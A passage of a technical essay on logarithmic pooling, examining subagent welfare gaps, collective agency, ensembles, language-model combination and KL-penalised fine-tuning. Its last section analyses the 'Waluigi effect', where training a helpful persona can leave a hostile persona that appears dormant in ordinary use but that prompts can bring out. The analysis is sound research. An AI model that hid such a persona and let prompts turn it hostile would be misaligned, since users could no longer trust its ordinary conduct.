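because the entropy of R falls short of the maximum by exactly KL(R || U). Both divergences are positive unless R is itself uniform, so every other member loses.

### The theorem about near-copies

Continuity suggests trying to split any P by making several copies of it and altering each one slightly, in the hope that all of them would gain. These subagents would barely differ from the whole. Lee and colleagues say that their analysis "rules out trivial duplication" of this kind, but a condition in their theorem leaves an important exception.

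They write each member as a tilt of the pool:

P_i(x) ∝ P(x) exp[ε h_i(x)]

The function h_i sets which outcomes member i favours more than the group does, and the small number ε sets how strongly. If Σ_i b_i h_i(x) = 0 for every x, the tilts cancel and the members pool to P. At ε = 0 every member equals P and has a gap of zero. For small ε the gap is approximately

Δ_i ≈ −ε Cov_P(h_i, log P)

A member thus gains, to first order, if it tilts towards outcomes to which the group assigns low probability, because pooling moves it back towards more probable ones. The tilts cancel, so the weighted average of these covariances is zero. If any member has a negative covariance, another must have a positive one, and that member loses when ε is small enough.

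This argument requires at least one nonzero covariance. The theorem includes this assumption, but the paper's summary of the result omits it. If every covariance is zero, the first-order terms vanish and the sign of the gap depends on the next term.

Take P = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and two equally weighted members. Member 1 multiplies the second outcome's probability by exp(0.1) and the third's by exp(−0.1), member 2 does the reverse, and both rescale:

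| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.8995 | 0.0552 | 0.0452 | 0.0003 |
| Member 2 | 0.8995 | 0.0452 | 0.0552 | 0.0003 |
| Pool | 0.9000 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | |

The covariances are zero because the two tilted outcomes are equally probable. Both members gain because the average of exp(0.1) and exp(−0.1) is slightly more than 1, so each member gives the rare outcomes a total probability of 0.10045, compared with 0.1 in the pool. Pooling shifts the difference to the outcome that both members prefer.

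### When near-copies can both gain

Neither this example nor the calculation that follows comes from the paper. Let h be a tilt with E_P[h] = 0, and let R be the member proportional to P exp(εh). To second order,

R(x) ≈ P(x) [1 + ε h(x) + ε² (h(x)² − E_P[h²])/2]

The member's log-probability is log P + εh plus a constant, so its gap has two parts. Let L(x) = log P(x) − E_P[log P]. Moving from R to P changes the expected value of log P by −ε E_P[hL] − (ε²/2) E_P[h²L], and it changes the expected value of εh by −ε² E_P[h²]. If h is uncorrelated with log P, then E_P[hL] = 0 and the sum is

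Δ ≈ −ε² E_P[h² (1 + (log P − E_P[log P])/2)]

For the example above, the formula gives 0.0003, which matches the exact gap. Replacing h with −h does not change the result, so two equally weighted members with opposite tilts either both gain or both lose.

Since E_P[log P] = −H(P), the factor in round brackets is negative exactly when an outcome's probability is below exp(−H(P) − 2). The gap is therefore positive if the tilt h is nonzero only on such rare outcomes. It must also satisfy two linear equations, E_P[h] = 0 and E_P[h log P] = 0. With three rare outcomes, these are two homogeneous equations in three unknowns, so they always have a nonzero solution. Therefore every strictly positive distribution with at least three outcomes rarer than exp(−H(P) − 2) splits into two near-copies that both gain. Two rare outcomes are enough if they are equally probable, because the two equations are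 then equivalent.

For P = (0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02), the threshold is about 0.088, so the last three outcomes are all rare enough. In one suitable tilt, one member multiplies their probabilities by about 1.027, 0.905 and 1.087, the other divides them by the same numbers, and both then rescale. Each member gains about 0.0003. But near the uniform distribution, log P hardly varies and the factor in brackets is close to 1, so near-copies can't all gain.

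There is no natural cutoff in the size of the gain between real subagents and trivial copies. The three-outcome example with a shared default, where each member gains 0.129, differs from these near-copies, with their gain of 0.0003, only in the size of the tilt. Each member in that example multiplies the pool's probability for one private outcome by 10 and divides that for the other by 10. With the same pool and a factor of 2, each gains 0.013, and with a factor of 1.1, each gains 0.0002. The gain falls smoothly towards zero as the factor approaches 1.

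### Picking out subagents in a large vocabulary

Language models meet the condition easily. Probabilities sum to one, so at most exp(H(P) + 2) outcomes can have a probability of exp(−H(P) − 2) or more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at least three tokens must be below that probability whenever the entropy is below about 9.5. The highest possible entropy for a vocabulary of this size is 11.5.

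Actual entropies are usually far lower. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at more than a million points while the model Qwen3-8B worked through competition mathematics problems. It was below 0.01 at about half of these points and above 0.672 at only 20% of them. For an entropy of 0.672 the threshold is about 0.069. At most 14 tokens can have a probability that high, so every other token in the vocabulary is rare enough to use in the construction.

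By this calculation, nearly any next-token distribution a language model produces has a decomposition in which all members gain, whatever goes on inside the model. Requiring the members to gain after every possible text wouldn't help much, because the same construction works after each text separately, always with weights of 1/2. So the existence of such a decomposition can't show that a network contains subagents, and the criterion can't determine which decomposition is right.

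The criterion is more informative if another method picks the candidate subagents first. Ren and colleagues do this by starting from the components of trained transformers. Another option is to require a subagent to have more than a probability distribution. *Notes on Compositional Agency* reports its author's understanding of a suggestion Ngo made in private, that a part is a subagent only if it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. A near-copy that exists only as a list of probabilities would fail that test.

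### A causal test of whether parts form one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as an agent if treating it as a single rational decision-maker correctly predicts what it does, including after someone intervenes on its circumstances. This definition does not depend on whether the parts gain.

They compare two causal models of the same system. The detailed model has a variable for each part's decision, and the simpler one has a single variable for the group's decision. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the rule that determines its value. For a decision, the mechanism is the policy behind it. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if, whenever a permitted change to the detailed model's mechanisms is translated into the simpler model, both models give the same distribution of results.

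A decision-maker in either model is an agent if its policy is rational for some utility function, whatever the other mechanisms are. In most of the paper, "rational" means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility, given the other decision-makers' policies. Any policy is rational in this sense for an agent that values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour responds to at least some changes in the other mechanisms.

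Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose action A earns a reward 30% of the time and action B 70%. An accurate critic predicts these rates, and the actor chooses B. If someone swaps the two rates, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to A. Although the critic aims only at accuracy and the actor only at a high prediction, together they behave just like one agent that maximises reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this single agent is a valid abstraction of the pair.

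Agents with the same goals can pass or fail the test depending on how they reason. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 if they both choose 0, 2 if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If each makes the best choice given the other's, they can get stuck at 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent in control of both choices would always choose 1 for both, so it is not a valid abstraction of the pair. But if each agent chooses as though the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair counts as one agent.

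Even if every part benefits, the whole may not be a non-trivial agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is not one if the parts' mechanisms never respond to changes in the other mechanisms. The proof assumes that every intervention in the simpler model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group's decision depends. Ann and Ben's pool would fail this test if their distributions stayed the same whatever happened in the canteen, even though both gain. A network's components do respond during training, which adjusts them when the data or the rewards change.

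Jørgensen and colleagues also apply the test to voting. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute, and modelled each country as one agent with a utility function of its own. They then changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate each change into new utilities for the countries. The baseline ignores the changes and predicts the original pollution levels:

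| Voting rule | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility, with payments that make honesty optimal | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The ranking resembles the one in Lee and colleagues' theory, where summing utilities can benefit everyone and a random dictatorship cannot, but the reasons are different. Summing fits here because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same mathematical form as the utility that the model assigns to a country. Under random dictatorship, no translation of the citizens' preferences can predict which citizen will be drawn.

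The good result for the median vote is also weaker evidence of agency than it seems. In the country model, country c pollutes q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q, where Q is total pollution, δ_c is a fixed estimate of how strongly the country reacts to that total, and α_c is the utility parameter that the network supplies. Setting α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q) exactly reproduces any pollution levels that a vote produces. The network receives every citizen's change in preferences and can output a new α_c each time, so in principle it could fit any deterministic voting rule. A low error then shows that the translation was easy to learn. The last member of a log pool had the same freedom, since it could be whatever the equation required. Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately leave the translation almost unrestricted because they think any further limits must come from the particular application.

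## Adding scores inside a neural network as a form of log pooling

Most language models and image classifiers end by computing a raw score, called a logit, for every outcome and using softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. The logits are often a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Lee and colleagues state that any such sum "corresponds exactly to logarithmic pooling", which would provide a natural set of candidate subagents. The algebra supports their claim, but it does not determine which distribution each subagent holds, and a subagent's gain depends on its distribution.

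### From a sum of logits to a product of distributions

Suppose two components give each outcome x the logits z_1(x) and z_2(x), and the network adds them. Softmax exponentiates the total, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

P(x) ∝ exp[z_1(x) + z_2(x)] = exp z_1(x) × exp z_2(x)

If component i acted alone, softmax would turn its logits into a distribution P_i(x) proportional to exp z_i(x). Because the network adds the two components' logits before applying softmax, its output is the product of P_1 and P_2, rescaled to sum to 1. For example, logits of (1.79, 1.10, 0) and (1.79, 0, 1.10) have exponentials of about (6, 3, 1) and (6, 1, 3), so the components' distributions are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Multiplying these gives (0.36, 0.03, 0.03), which rescales to about (0.857, 0.071, 0.071).

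Both distributions have an exponent of 1 here, whereas the log pool of Lee and colleagues has weights that sum to one. To write the output as such a pool, pick positive weights b_i that sum to one and divide each component's logits by its weight:

P_i(x) ∝ exp[z_i(x)/b_i]

Raising this distribution to the power b_i cancels the division by b_i, so the pool is still proportional to exp[z_1(x) + z_2(x)] for any positive weights. With weights of 1/2, the first component's logits double and its distribution becomes (0.783, 0.196, 0.022). With ten equally weighted components, each one's logits would be multiplied by ten.

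### One output, opposite verdicts

Suppose the earlier members with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 are two components of a network that adds their logits. Their odds of 1.5 and 2.33 multiply to 3.5. The table shows four ways to describe this network:

| Weights | Members' odds | Welfare gap of member 1 | Welfare gap of member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 2.33 | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.25 and 5.44 | 0.069 | −0.114 |
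| 0.2 and 0.8 | 7.59 and 2.88 | −0.215 | 0.037 |
| 0.32 and 0.68 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

With unit weights, both members gain, as before. With weights of 1/2, member 2 loses, and with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, member 1 loses instead. In the last row, both members are copies of the output, so neither gains nor loses. With three outcomes, changing the weights can turn a gain into a loss for both components at once. For example, the components with exponentials (6, 3, 1) and (6, 1, 3) each gain 0.21 under unit weights and lose 0.006 under weights of 1/2.

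Lee and colleagues don't discuss this dependence, but a short calculation shows how it works. Let a component have logits z and weight b, and let R_b be the distribution proportional to exp(z/b). Its welfare gap is

Δ = (1/b) (E_P[z] − E_(R_b)[z])

A higher weight makes R_b flatter, which lowers the average of z under R_b but doesn't change its average under P. The component therefore gains if its weight is above a critical value and loses if it is below. If the average of z under P is no higher than its plain average over all outcomes, the component loses at every weight.

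At the critical weight, R_b has the same average logit as P. The same condition gives R_b the best expected log score, among all choices of b, when outcomes follow P. A component therefore gains exactly when the chosen scale makes it underconfident as a predictor of the network's output.

Weights that sum to one can therefore benefit every component only if the critical weights sum to less than one. For the components with odds of 1.5 and 2.33, the critical weights are 0.32 and 0.68, which sum to exactly one, in line with the theorem that members can't all gain when there are only two outcomes. For the components with exponentials (6, 3, 1) and (6, 1, 3), each critical weight is 0.506, so again no such weights benefit both. If a network instead added half of Ann's log-probabilities to half of Ben's, each critical weight would be about 0.467, and both would gain at any weights between 0.467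 and 0.533.

This test removes the arbitrary scale, but it takes the components as given. Adding any function of x to one component's logits and subtracting it from another's also leaves the output unchanged, which is why decompositions were so easy to find.

### Contributions to the final layer

In a transformer, each attention head and feed-forward block adds a vector to a running total, which a final linear layer converts into logits. The logits are therefore a sum of contributions, one from each vector. But before the final layer, the network rescales the total by a factor that depends on all the blocks, so removing one block changes the contributions of the others. Later blocks also use the output of earlier ones, and this influence doesn't appear as a separate term in the sum.

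Adding logits can also represent combining evidence. In *Logical Activation Functions*, Lowe, Earle and colleagues (2022) start from the log-odds form of Bayes's rule, where the updated logit is the prior logit plus a log-likelihood ratio for each independent piece of evidence. They note that a linear layer computes a similar weighted sum, with weights that can reflect how much to trust each source. On this interpretation, odds of 1.5 and 2.33 are two findings in favour of the same outcome, and the combined odds of 3.5 are correct if the prior was even. This is the same multiplicative pooling used for the flood experts. It makes unit weights natural, and each component needs only a likelihood ratio, not preferences of its own.

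The earlier layers do more than add evidence. For example, two independent events that each have a probability of 0.5 both have a logit of 0, so adding their logits gives 0, but the probability that both occur is 0.25, which has a logit of −1.10. Lowe and colleagues designed activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers, to approximate logical operations such as AND. They tested them in a small network that had to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were positive. The network classified every case correctly with one of these functions, but only 60% with ReLU, a standard activation function. A log pool of contributions to the final layer describes only the last step of such a computation.

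### Ensembles of separately trained networks

An ensemble is a set of networks whose outputs are combined. If each network was trained separately, it has its own distribution, so no choice of scale is needed. Averaging the logits of n networks gives the log pool of their distributions with weights of 1/n, and averaging their probabilities gives the linear pool.

Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compared these two pools with the rest of the Hölder family, in which the linear pool has order 1 and the log pool is the limit at order 0. They trained ensembles of ten networks on each of three data sets and repeated this five times. They measured cross-entropy (the average log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better) on test data.

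| Data set | Task | Best order |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs in 100 classes | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| DermaMNIST | skin lesions in 7 classes, one of which covers about two thirds of the images | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| IMDb | positive and negative film reviews | 0.6 to 1 |

Neither pool was always better. The linear pool did relatively poorly on the skin lesions. Razafindralambo and colleagues mention an earlier study by Buchanan and others that also favoured averaging logits when some classes are rare.

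Pools of every order from 0 to 1 beat the individual networks on all three data sets. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that for these orders, the pool's log score is never below the average of its members' scores, whatever the outcome. The log pool's guaranteed surplus, described earlier, is a special case. The guarantee fails outside this range. Suppose two classifiers assign three outcomes the probabilities (0.9, 0.03, 0.07) and (0.9, 0.07, 0.03). Taking the higher probability for each outcome and rescaling gives the first outcome only 0.865, which is worse than either classifier if that outcome is correct.

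Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, found stronger support for the log pool. They combined networks that receive different kinds of input, such as sound and video. On CREMA-D, a small audio-visual data set, averaging logits was more accurate than averaging probabilities for ensembles of two to eight networks. This may be because such networks can rule out different answers. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, two experts each give only 0.04% to a different one of three outcomes and split the rest equally between the other two. The log pool gives about 95% to the outcome that neither expert rules out, while the linear pool gives it 50%.

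In an ensemble that averages logits equally, the number of networks per input type sets that type's total weight. Burenko and Vetrov propose making this number proportional to one divided by the type's validation loss, which is its cross-entropy on held-out data. If the losses are 1 and 3, an ensemble of four should contain three networks of the better type and one of the other. For an ensemble of two, the formula gives 1.5 and 0.5, and their rule for breaking ties assigns both places to the better type. They found the same pattern in experiments on CIFAR-100, which they divided into two artificial input types, one with 95% of the images and one with 5%. Using only the better type was more accurate for ensembles of two, but mixed ensembles were more accurate with four or more networks.

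One can also learn the weights from data. Roche did this for a breast cancer data set, with one simple model per feature, and found no clear relation between a feature's weight and how well it separated the classes by itself. A component's weight is therefore a poor measure of its quality, since an informative feature can get little weight when others carry the same information.

### Average error minus diversity

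An ensemble benefits from disagreement among its members, and for the log pool there is an exact formula for the benefit. Let D be the true distribution of outcomes, and measure a forecast's error by the KL divergence from D to the forecast. As shown earlier, the pool's log score exceeds its members' weighted average by −log Z = Σ_i b_i KL(P || P_i), whatever the outcome. Averaging over D therefore gives

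KL(D || P) = Σ_i b_i KL(D || P_i) − Σ_i b_i KL(P || P_i)

The ensemble's error is the average error of its members minus the ensemble's diversity, which measures how far the members are from the pool. Diversity can be computed without knowing the correct answers. In an earlier example, two members held (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), and their log pool was (0.556, 0.222, 0.222). If the first outcome is correct, the members' average error is 0.693 and the pool's error is 0.588. If the second is correct, the average is 1.609 and the pool's error is 1.504. The diversity is the difference, 0.105 in both cases.

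Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace this line of work to results for squared error (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) and for KL divergence (Heskes, 1998). Under squared error, if two networks predict 2 and 6 and the true value is 3, their average error is 5. Their mean prediction, 4, has an error of 1, and the difference, 4, is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. Heskes considered models trained on different samples of data and split their expected error into unavoidable noise, the error of a central model (bias) and the models' average divergence from that centre (variance). The centre is the models' rescaled geometric mean, so the log pool is the natural "average model" when error is measured by KL divergence.

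Wood and colleagues combine these results into one formula, in which an ensemble's expected loss is its members' average bias plus their average variance minus their diversity. They conclude that one shouldn't maximise diversity alone, because changes that increase it can also increase the other two terms. The formula doesn't hold for every measure of error. When error is just the number of wrong answers, for example, the effect of disagreement depends on what the correct answers are. The formula also depends on how the ensemble combines its members. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that the KL version doesn't cover majority voting or averaged probabilities in general.

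The KL formula also requires weights that sum to one. Suppose two members both hold (0.6, 0.4) and the second outcome occurs. Each member has a log score of −0.92, but their product with unit weights gives that outcome a probability of 0.31 and scores −1.18. If the members are instead rescaled to have weights of 1/2 while the output stays fixed, each member equals the output, and the pool scores the same as its members. Whether the network scores worse than its members therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of weights, as does whether the members gain.

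When an ensemble's members train together on the loss of their combined output, that loss doesn't determine their separate distributions. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) defines diversity as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, and observes that joint training encourages it by default. Adding a function to one member's logits and subtracting it from another's leaves an equally weighted log pool unchanged, but can raise the members' average loss and their diversity by the same amount. High diversity can therefore come from errors that cancel, with no benefit to the ensemble. The components of a single network also train together, so the loss doesn't determine their separate distributions either.

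In 2015, *Why M Heads are Better than One* reported that networks trained on the average of their probabilities did worse than networks trained on the average of their scores. It attributed the difference to less stable gradients, the signals that adjust a network during training, when probabilities were averaged.

### Combining language models

Systems that combine several language models usually average their next-token probabilities, as *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes. The main alternative is the product of experts, which multiplies the models' distributions with unit weights. Geoffrey Hinton introduced it around 1999 and developed it in a 2002 paper on how to train such products. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) repeats his argument that products suit distributions over many outcomes better than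 averages do. Averaging may select a token that has a high probability under one model and a very low probability under the others, which must then continue a text they would hardly ever have produced. But when the models had different vocabularies, simple ways of matching their tokens worked well overall with averaging and sometimes failed catastrophically with products.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the linear pool, the log pool and rules that take the lowest or highest probability. The experiments used three small open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families, and combined either one model under two prompts or two models under the same prompt. The five tasks were writing database queries, solving school mathematics problems, sorting words, answering multiple-choice questions and producing text in a fixed format.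 Taking the lowest probability worked best overall, and the log pool consistently beat the linear pool. The ensembles usually beat their best member, except on the multiple-choice questions.

These results partly reflect how Chan and colleagues measured accuracy, as the total probability of correct answers. By that measure, a log pool can beat its best member, but a linear pool can't, because its accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies. If the first outcome is correct in the example with (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), both members and the linear pool have an accuracy of 50%, while the log pool's failure to preserve the agreed probability raises its accuracy to 56%.

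If one always takes the most likely answer, the linear pool can be right more often than either model alone. Suppose one model gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, and on a second question these probabilities are swapped. Each model's most likely answer is right on only one question, but the linear pool gives the correct answer a probability of 0.65 on both, so its most likely answer is right both times.

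Chan and colleagues also show that pooling one token at a time differs from pooling whole texts. They gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and generated 200 completions by multiplying the next-token probabilities from the two prompts. They scored each completion by this token-level product, by the product of its probabilities as a whole text, and by its probability after the combined prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-text product correlated at 0.958 with the probability after the combined prompt, but the token-level product correlated at only 0.090. The token-level product favoured bland completions such as "a great guy", because their opening words are plausible after both prompts, while the whole-text product favoured "Carl Sagan".

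For example, suppose two models both begin a text with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, one model continues with C 99% of the time and with D 1% of the time, and the other does the reverse. After B, both always continue the same way. If we pool one token at a time with equal weights, the text begins with A 60% of the time. If we pool whole texts with equal weights, it begins with B 77% of the time, because the models' predictions after A differ so much. Lee and colleagues analyse a single step with the preceding text fixed, so their results about gains apply to the choice of the next token and don't automatically carry over to whole texts.

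Some methods use weights that vary or are negative. *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models* (2025) averages the log-probabilities of models that see different lengths of preceding text, giving more weight to models that are more confident in their top token. If two models give their top tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their weights are 0.87 and 0.13. The weights sum to one, but they change with the models' distributions, so theorems about log pools with fixed weights don't apply from one token to the next.

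*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) concerns models that know about events after the date from which they are supposed to make a forecast. The method adds α times the difference between the logits of two other models, q and p, to the logits of the main model P. The result is proportional to

P(x) q(x)^α p(x)^(−α)

The exponents sum to one, so if all three models give the same distribution, the method returns that distribution. But one exponent is negative, so the method can favour one token over another even when all three models give the first a lower probability, as in the earlier example with exponents of 2 and −1.

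### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from the original. Lee and colleagues mention this penalty as a way to preserve the model's existing abilities. Let P_0 be the original model, r(x) the reward for a text x, and λ the strength of the penalty. The aim is to choose the distribution P that maximises

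E_P[r] − λ KL(P || P_0)

Let P*(x) = P_0(x) exp[r(x)/λ]/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then equals λ log Z − λ KL(P || P*). Only the second term depends on P, and it is highest when P = P*. The best fine-tuned model is therefore P*, whose log-probabilities are the original model's plus r/λ, minus the constant log Z. Actual training only approximates this optimum.

For example, let P_0 be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), let the rewards be 0, 0.69 and 1.39, and let λ be 1. The exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2 and 4, so the optimum is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.61 and the KL divergence from P_0 rises from 0 to 0.14, so the objective rises from 0.35 to 0.47.

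The fine-tuned model is a product of experts in which the original model P_0 and the softmax of r/λ each have a weight of 1. We can also write it as a log pool with weights that sum to one and keep the original model as a member. If the original has weight b, the other member must be proportional to P_0(x) exp[r(x)/(λ(1 − b))], which is the optimum for a weaker penalty of λ(1 − b). With b = 1/2, the fine-tuned model is midway, on the log scale, between the original and a more heavily tuned model with half the penalty. In the example, that more heavily tuned model is (0.18, 0.35, 0.47).

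Neither member gains from this compromise. The welfare gap is −0.32 for the original model and −0.20 for the more heavily tuned model, even though fine-tuning achieved the best possible value of its objective. Optimizing that objective therefore does not guarantee that every member benefits.

For a language model, x is a whole text, so the reward doesn't directly give each token a bonus. The optimum multiplies a token's original probability by the average of exp(r/λ) over the original model's possible continuations after that token. This adds the log of that average to the token's logit, but the added term depends on what the original model would write next, so it isn't a separate component with fixed preferences.

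### Measuring gains in a trained network

Ren and colleagues measure welfare gaps in a trained network, but Lee and colleagues don't. Any such measurement depends on the scale of the components' logits. Reporting each component's critical weight as well as its gap would show whether a result holds when the scale changes. It would also identify components that lose at every weight, which is a more robust finding than a gain at one weight.

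Lee and colleagues present their analysis as a theoretical baseline that applies if the members of a decomposition exist at the level of probabilities. They say these members need not be interpretable to humans or correspond to any identifiable circuit in the network.

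## Opposed personas in language models: what the pooling model predicts

People who train chatbots have reported that giving a model a good trait can make the opposite trait easier to bring out. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo (2023) named this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues try to explain it by treating a model's helpful and hostile personas as members of a log pool.

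### Nardo's explanation

Nardo imagines a prompt in which a chatbot named Bob insists that he hates croissants. The text could come from an advert, or from a novel about someone who secretly loves croissants and hides it to avoid the police. A model trained to continue text must allow for both, so it acts as a mixture of a sincere character (the "luigi") and a pretender (the "waluigi"). Nardo adds that most of the information in a character goes into specifying its traits, so reversing them takes little extra information, and that stories often give a hero an opposite.

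Nardo also conjectured that long conversations tend to end with the model acting as the waluigi, because a single lapse rules out the sincere character, while good behaviour never rules out a pretender. One commenter objected with a toy case in which Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so the chance that a B ever appears is only 50%. Another commenter replied that models have limited memory. If the model sees only the last ten letters, the odds never go above 1,024 to 1, and a B will eventually appear. If Waluigi writes only B from then on, Luigi never returns. Nardo later conceded that the switch isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a post from September 2023, argues that the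 effect shouldn't occur for simple traits if the original training data already contain both the trait and its opposite.

The toy case is a linear pool whose weights follow Bayes's rule, like the pool of the two engineers after the alarm. In a log pool, B would have a probability of zero for as long as Luigi had any weight, because he gives it a probability of zero. Nardo describes the mixture both as a pool whose weights update by Bayes's rule and as one whose logits interpolate between those of the characters. The log-pool theorem of Lee and colleagues is therefore a new explanation of the effect, not a formalisation of the argument about pretenders.

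### Small changes in the weights

Suppose a chatbot can answer a request helpfully, evasively or with hostility, and three personas pool to its output:

| | Helpful | Evasive | Hostile | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 | 0.6 |
| Waluigi | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.762 | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.3 |
| Log pool | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | |

Lee and colleagues describe each persona by its centred log profile, which is its log-probability for each outcome minus the average under the pool:

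v_i(x) = log P_i(x) − E_P[log P_i]

Luigi's profile is (0.79, −0.59, −1.98). Waluigi's is the same with the signs reversed, and the neutral persona's is zero everywhere.

To compare profiles, they use an inner product that weights each outcome by its probability under the pool:

⟨f, g⟩ = Σ_x P(x) f(x) g(x)

The inner product of two profiles is their covariance under P. The length of f is ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩. Luigi's profile has length 1.01, and its inner product with Waluigi's is −1.02. Lee and colleagues call a persona anti-aligned with Luigi if its profile's inner product with Luigi's is negative, and aligned otherwise, so the neutral persona, whose inner product is zero, counts as aligned.

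The profiles show how the output responds to a small change in the weights. The log of the pool is Σ_i b_i log P_i(x) − log Z. Raising b_i slightly adds log P_i(x) per unit of weight, and it raises log Z by E_P[log P_i] per unit. The difference between these is v_i(x), so if P' is the new output,

log [P'(x)/P(x)] ≈ Σ_i Δb_i v_i(x)

For example, moving 0.1 of weight from the neutral persona to Luigi should change the log-probabilities by about (0.079, −0.059, −0.198). The exact changes are (0.074, −0.064, −0.203).

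Let ΔL be this change in the log-probabilities. Lee and colleagues show that KL(P' || P) is approximately ‖ΔL‖²/2 when the change is small. Limiting the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original is therefore roughly the same as limiting the length of ΔL to some small number ε.

### What must happen when a persona gains weight

Suppose training raises the weight of a helpful persona H by δ, while the output may change only by a ΔL of length ε or less. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two functions is never more than the product of their lengths, so ⟨ΔL, v_H⟩ is at most ε‖v_H‖. Substituting the sum for ΔL and ignoring its small error gives

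δ‖v_H‖² + Σ_(i≠H) Δb_i ⟨v_i, v_H⟩ ≤ ε‖v_H‖

If ε is less than δ‖v_H‖, the first term alone exceeds the limit, so the sum over the other personas must be negative. This requires an anti-aligned persona to gain weight or an aligned one to lose it.

Lee and colleagues then consider a special case with a single anti-aligned persona W, in which no aligned persona loses weight. They conclude that W's weight must rise by at least

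(δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖) / |⟨v_W, v_H⟩|

But the weights must still sum to one, so if H gains δ and no other aligned persona loses weight, W must lose at least δ. Every term on the left of the inequality is then zero or positive, so the output must move by at least about δ‖v_H‖. This violates the theorem's last condition, so the assumptions of the special case can never all hold at once.

The general idea survives if a neutral persona supplies the weight, because its inner product with H is zero and its loss doesn't affect the inequality. The table shows three ways to raise Luigi's weight from 0.6 to 0.7:

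| Source of the extra weight | Luigi | Waluigi | Neutral | Hostile replies | Hostile replies if a prompt removes Luigi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (original pool) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14% | 45% |
| Waluigi | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 9% | 33% |
| Neutral | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12% | 49% |
| Neutral, with Waluigi also gaining 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14% | 64% |

The output moves the most when Luigi's extra weight comes from Waluigi, as the special case requires. In the last row, Waluigi's extra weight exactly cancels Luigi's, so the output doesn't move. With a limit of ε = 0.05, Waluigi would have to gain about 0.05 in weight.

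The last row also shows that a heavier Waluigi is not harmful in itself, since hostile replies are no more common than before. The Waluigi effect occurs when someone tries to bring out the opposite trait, which the theorem doesn't model. The final column adds the assumption that a prompt can remove Luigi and rescale the other weights. Under that assumption, the chatbot looks unchanged in ordinary use but becomes much easier to turn hostile. A prompt that only multiplied the odds of a hostile reply would affect both pools equally, because their outputs are identical.

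Lee and colleagues also use the word "necessarily" for this result, which is too strong. If the pool contained two copies of Luigi, one could gain weight from the other without any change to Waluigi. Training could also stay within the limit by raising Luigi's weight less. The optimum for fine-tuning with a KL penalty does not require strengthening one persona and then cancelling the effect with another. In their lay summary for the conference, Lee and colleagues say only that strengthening an aligned persona "may" strengthen an opposed one, which is closer to what the inequality supports.

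The argument barely uses unanimity. Lee and colleagues use openness, the result that distributions near a unanimously beneficial pool are also unanimously beneficial, as a reason for the output to stay near the original. The proof of the inequality does not use the welfare gap. In the example, the inequality holds even though the gap is negative for both Luigi (−0.40) and Waluigi (−1.58).

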